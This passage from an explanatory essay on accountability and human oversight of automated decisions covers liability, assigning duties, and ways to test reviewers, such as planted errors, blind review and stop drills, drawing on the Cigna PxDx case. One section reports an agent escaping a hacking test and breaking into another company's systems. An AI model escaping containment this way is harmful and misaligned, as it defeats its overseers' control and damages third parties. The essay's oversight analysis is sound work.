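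The Uber test car failed the tracking condition because neither the software nor the distracted driver, Vasquez, responded in time to an obvious reason to brake: a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Whether the car met the tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez knew her role, but Uber did little to help her stay attentive. Someone at the company may have understood both the software's limits and the weakness of relying on a single driver. If nobody did, Uber should have made sure that somebody did before sending the car out.

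The tracing condition also addresses Matthias's main point, because it doesn't require the person to predict each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knowingly puts a car on public roads when nobody can predict its behaviour well enough can fairly be blamed for that decision. The two conditions are less helpful for deciding how much the person must know, or whose reasons should prevail when a company's conflict with a pedestrian's.

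### Liability, named managers and the view that no special gap exists

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to find the faulty line of code. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms with many contributors because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to the companies best placed to prevent the harm. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may simply pay, and that liability does nothing about risky behaviour that hasn't yet caused provable harm. Liability also doesn't require anyone to explain a decision.

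Another approach is to name the responsible individuals in advance. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms must document what each senior manager is responsible for, and the regulator can penalise managers personally. Such a rule might have helped at HMRC, which stopped families' Child Benefit without any single senior official in charge. But Reed and colleagues caution that regulators' guidance tends to reduce such duties to something like due diligence, and a 2026 review for Britain's financial regulator left open how far AI autonomy should excuse a firm. A manager who can't get information from suppliers, or has no budget to act on it, may also end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

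Some philosophers deny that AI creates a special problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society accepts occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable care. They think it can also accept machine failures if engineers make them as rare as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of the risk. This argument is persuasive for true accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI the way engineers have for bridges, and that leaving the standard to technical experts lets them judge their own work.

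In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) agrees that responsibility belongs with people and organisations, but argues that an AI agent, unlike an employee, has no career to lose. The threat of a lawsuit therefore affects the agent's actions only if the organisation has already turned that threat into limits, checks and logs.

DeBardeleben applies this to an incident of July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no person directed each step. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, had weakened its tendency to refuse them, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore rejects the description "went rogue", because it suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model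 and distracts from the company's choices. OpenAI didn't need to predict the agent's individual actions to know that it might get out, though Matthias's argument is most tempting in cases like this, where nobody could have predicted them.

### Matching duties to people

An organisation can prevent most accountability gaps by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. It can work through these steps for each serious error on its list:

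1. Write down what someone would have to do about the error, such as stop it, repair the cause, explain it or compensate the victim.
2. Name one person for each duty, and a deputy for when that person is away.
3. Ask whether the person would learn of the problem in time, could act without asking permission, and has the staff, hours and money to do so.
4. If any of these is missing, supply it or give the duty to someone who already has it.
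5. If the duty depends on a supplier, put it in the contract, including how quickly the supplier must report faults.
6. If nobody can perform the duty, take the action that makes it necessary out of the system's role.

For the refund agent, the result might be:

| Duty | Who | Knowledge | Power | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject wrong refunds above €50 | Refund clerk | The order and the customer's messages | Can reject any of them | Six minutes per request |
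| Stop the agent | Duty manager | An alert about unusual payments | Can switch it off at once | Staff who can take over the open cases |
| Find errors in small refunds | Head of customer service | A weekly random sample | Can lower the €50 limit | Staff time to check the sample |
| Repair the agent | Integrator | Logs and fault reports from the shop | Can change the software | A paid maintenance contract |
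| Explain and put right | Complaints officer | The record of each decision | Can reopen a case and pay | A compensation budget |
| Withdraw the agent | Shop's director | Regular reports of errors | Can end its use | Money to handle refunds by hand |

The fourth step is the most likely to cause an argument, because it often moves a duty to someone more senior. If the clerk can't reject a refund without a manager's consent, the manager should answer for refunds that go through. If the director wants to keep the clerk responsible, the director has to give the clerk the power to reject refunds.

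When the agent pays the 40 wrong customers, the shop can use the table to decide who should answer. It would be unfair to blame the clerk, who never saw those payments because each was below €50. The head of customer service chose how many small refunds to check and should be able to explain that number. If the integrator knew of the fault and kept quiet, the shop can claim its losses under the contract.

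## Testing whether oversight works

The shop's list of duties names a clerk who can reject wrong refunds, but an auditor still has to check whether the clerk does so. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two ways to do this. In a checklist audit, the auditor checks for items taken from the law, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the reviewers about automation bias. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while the tester records which wrong outputs they notice and correct.

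A checklist works well for proving that oversight is missing, but much less well for proving that it works. The Australian aged care delegate would fail the first question about authority, and an auditor could tell from the staff manual alone. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would pass, since they had a prompt, a way to refuse and the authority to use it, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Checklists are also hard to finish, because an auditor can always add a finer requirement, such as a maximum shift length. Without agreed standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

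An empirical test measures the results of oversight directly, but it requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the findings may not apply in another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

How much work a test takes depends heavily on the question, though. Working out which of several screen designs helps reviewers most is a research project. Finding out whether the benefits office's five reviewers notice a wrongly stopped payment takes much less work. At 10.5 minutes each, 50 test files take less than nine hours of the reviewers' time in total, plus the preparation.

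Any such test needs a right answer to compare decisions with. There is usually a right answer to whether a claimant owes a debt. But fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so a tester checking for fairness has to choose one and say which.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 90 of them:

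| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs stopped, out of 100 | 80 | 9 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 900 | 10 | 81 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 9% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 9% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | 172 |

Reviewer B would have done as well by rejecting every eleventh file without reading it. Without a reviewer, only 100 decisions would have been wrong.

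Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their readiness to reject. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Reviewer A scores about 3.1 and Reviewer B scores 0. If A became more suspicious without becoming any more skilled, A might catch 90% of the errors, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 3.2%. A would then leave 10 errors and create 29 new ones. That could still be the better result if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

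Review reduces wrong decisions only if reviewers stop more errors than they create. This means that *m* × *c* must be larger than (1 − *m*) × *f*, where *m* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. In the benefits office's doubtful files, 12% of decisions are wrong, so reviewers who catch 70% of the errors still make things worse if their false alarm rate is above about 9.5%.

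### Overrides in Poland

Advisers in Polish job centres changed the profiling software's category in fewer than one in 100 cases. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of unemployed people were placed in a group that the rules excluded from most employment programmes.

Later research makes it unlikely that the rate was so low because the software was accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of adjusting it to the results. The pressure from managers against overrides, which the EDPS describes, explains the rate better.

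Even so, nobody can calculate a catch rate from that rate, because there is no record of the category each person should have had. The civil rights group Panoptykon (2016) criticised the scheme as opaque and discriminatory and called for more transparency. After criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

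### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Review time is more informative when an auditor compares it with the difficulty of the case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they take no longer when the system's work is more complex. In the benefits office, a claim from someone with six employers should take longer to review than a claim from someone with one, so if both take 90 seconds, the reviewer probably isn't reading the payslips.

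The best-known case involves Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PxDx program compares the procedure on a medical bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as grounds for it. If the two don't match, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the refusal. Using internal records, ProPublica reported in 2023 that these doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

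Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of refusals also suggests that reviews were very short. According to the same records, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Working eight hours every weekday and doing nothing else, the doctor would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On its website, Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, doctors review the rest, and the doctors have no incentive to refuse them. It also says the process involves no algorithms, only software that matches codes, but such software is an algorithmic system in the sense used here.

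Patients sued Cigna over health plans that promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that Cigna's reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", conflicts with their plain language. The judge added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

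At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish how long anyone spent. Some of the original plaintiffs lost part of their case because the evidence indicated that PxDx had never handled their claims. In a *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) filed with the court, Cigna called the 1.2 seconds inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. Under the timetable in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides will still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

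The software has already compared the two codes, probably without mistakes, so Cigna's best argument, that comparing them is simple, doesn't show that a doctor's review adds anything. A doctor can add something only by considering what the codes leave out, and that usually means opening the patient's record. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 vitamin D test confirmed that he had a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then read the man's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

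Review time can therefore prove that oversight failed, if it is very short, but not that it worked, since a reviewer may have left the file open without reading it. It helps to record which documents reviewers open and whether they ask for more when the stakes rise, as Mitchell and colleagues also propose.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors. The benefits office can take old files in which staff have established the right answer, attach a wrong decision to each and put them in the reviewers' queue. Reviewers should know that the office does this, but not which files it has altered. The office also has to make sure that planted decisions don't take effect if a reviewer approves them. Airports have long tested security staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they watch.

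Suppose the reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 70%, but with so few files the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 81%. If they caught 140 of 200, the interval would run from about 63% to 76%.

If each of the five reviewers gets ten of the 50 files, the office can't rank the reviewers, because someone who catches seven of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The test can still expose a reviewer who never looks, because a person who normally catches 70% would almost never miss all ten.

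Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, because people find errors more easily when there are more of them. Adding 50 to one week's 1,000 doubtful files would raise the share of wrong decisions from 12% to about 16%, but spreading them over ten weeks would hardly change it. Planted errors also need to resemble the system's real mistakes, including those it makes with high confidence. Even then, they test only for errors that somebody has thought of, so nobody would have planted an error involving four-weekly pay before the office discovered that fault.

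Auditors of AI agents should also test the agents' own reports, because reviewers rely on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving the agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure. They also recommend comparing its summaries with the raw log of its actions.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the software's output. High agreement between the two is weak evidence that oversight works, because two people who each approve 95% of files at random will agree on about 90% of them.

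The errors that second reviewers find are more useful, because they give an estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate. If the second reviewer finds 50 errors in a batch and the first had stopped 40 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 80%. This estimate is too high if both tend to overlook the same difficult errors, which is likely when they have had the same training. If the batch includes files where the first reviewer overrode the software, blind review also reveals false alarms, which planted errors can't. When the two reviewers disagree, someone with more time should settle the case, if necessary by phoning the claimant.

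### Files that nobody reviewed

None of these measures covers the 9,000 decisions a week that the benefits office doesn't review, which contain 80 errors. If the office checks a random sample of 200 of them, the sample has about a 17% chance of containing no errors. A clean sample of 200 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 134 errors a week, so a manager who relies on it to report that the unreviewed decisions are fine could be wrong.

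The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample notices every error in it. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the chance of finding nothing rises to about 29%. The office would need a sample of about 335 files to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one error. Checking them would take nearly 59 hours at 10.5 minutes each, a third of the team's weekly time on files. The office can spread the work over several weeks, provided it doesn't treat each small clean sample as reassuring.

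Langer and colleagues list the system's performance with and without oversight among the things to measure. The office reviews the 1,000 most doubtful files, and there is little difference between the 990th and the 1,010th, so it could make this comparison near the cut-off. It could choose at random which files around that point go to a reviewer, later examine all of them thoroughly, and compare the errors that remain in both groups. Few errors lie near the cut-off, so the test would take months, but it would measure what reviewers add in real work.

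### Appeals

Appeals take an auditor little work because other people have already checked the decisions, but they cover only those who complain. ProPublica reported on a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a US House committee. She wrote that customers of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans under the public scheme for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance. About 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned.

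On those figures, Cigna's plans reversed about 16% of all refusals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between 16% and 96% of refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were also mistakes. The true share is probably well below 96%, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The figures also concern a different process from PxDx. Appeals would reveal even less about PxDx, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

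An appeal may succeed because the patient sent new documents, even if the first reviewer was careful. Whoever decides the appeal should record whether the first reviewer had the evidence that led to the reversal. In the benefits office, a reversal based on a payslip that was already in the file means that the first reviewer missed an error.

### Drills in stopping the system

An organisation can test whether it is able to stop a system by stopping it in a drill. Someone tells the duty manager that the software is sending debt letters to people who owe nothing, and an observer times each step until the last letter is blocked. If the benefits software makes its 10,000 decisions in a 40-hour week, it makes another 750 during three hours of phone calls.

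Some drills should take place while the named official is on leave, to test the deputy too. A drill on a copy of the system tests the stop button, but not whether existing payments continue or staff can handle the waiting cases by hand. To test those, the office has to stop the real system occasionally, at a quiet hour. Knight Capital's technicians might have discovered in such a drill that the firm had no procedure for disconnecting its router.

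### Gaming and surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to these measures: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Requiring a minimum override rate will produce more reviewers like Reviewer B, and requiring a minimum review time leads people to leave files open. Reviewers can learn to recognise planted files by an old date or a familiar name, and warn one another.

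Managers can game the measures too. They may plant obvious errors, announce a drill the day before, or make the appeals process so tedious that few people use it. Someone outside the reviewers' department should therefore choose the test files and the dates. Comparing measures also helps, because it is hard to fake several at once. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but appeals keep turning up mistakes that were visible in the file, the planted errors are probably too easy.

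Measuring reviewers' work also means monitoring them, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that an employer can reuse the data to judge staff performance. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them a reason to hurry, whatever the company intended. The benefits office can avoid much of this by telling reviewers what it records, reporting results only for the whole team and deleting individual records after a short time. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss a planted error should get a break, a change of task or more training.

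That approach is fair to a tired reviewer, and it keeps people from hiding their mistakes. It can't be absolute, because claimants also have an interest in knowing that someone reads their files. If a reviewer misses every planted error month after month, despite enough time and training, the office has to take that person off the work.

### When an oversight arrangement has failed

Legal scholars at the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe noted that the law alone can't settle how much oversight is enough, because any threshold involves a value judgement. The senior official who answers for the system should make that judgement and write down the numerical threshold before the test, because otherwise almost any result will look acceptable afterwards.

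Suppose the official who runs the benefits office requires reviewers to catch at least 60% of the errors in the doubtful files, which would let through no more than 48 of the 120. The reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, but the interval starts at 56%, so the office hasn't shown that they meet the requirement. They would have had to catch at least 37. It makes sense to use the lower end of the interval because the office wants to rely on its reviewers. If the result is close, the office can plant more errors before it changes anything.

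Other results call for different responses:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss errors although the evidence was in the file | Redesign the screen, the role or the workload, then test again |
| Reviewers create more errors than they stop | Suspend their overrides except where a second person agrees, and redesign the review |
| No single file reveals the error | Compare results across many cases, and stop using the software for those decisions if nobody can |
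| Reviewers recognise errors but may not correct them | Give them the power, or stop presenting them as a safeguard |
| Stopping the system takes longer than the harm does | Suspend the system until a drill succeeds |
| Reviewers fail again after a redesign | Keep only the decisions that the organisation would let the software make alone |

The office should withdraw the whole system if no such decisions remain, or if the law requires a person's judgement that the arrangement can't provide. Otherwise it should first compare the system with what would replace it. If staff working by hand got 4% of claims wrong, the 10,000 weekly decisions would contain 400 errors, compared with 116 under the office's best review plan. The office might then keep the software for approving claims and return refusals and debt letters to staff. It would also have to measure the staff's error rate, since the 4%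 is only a guess.
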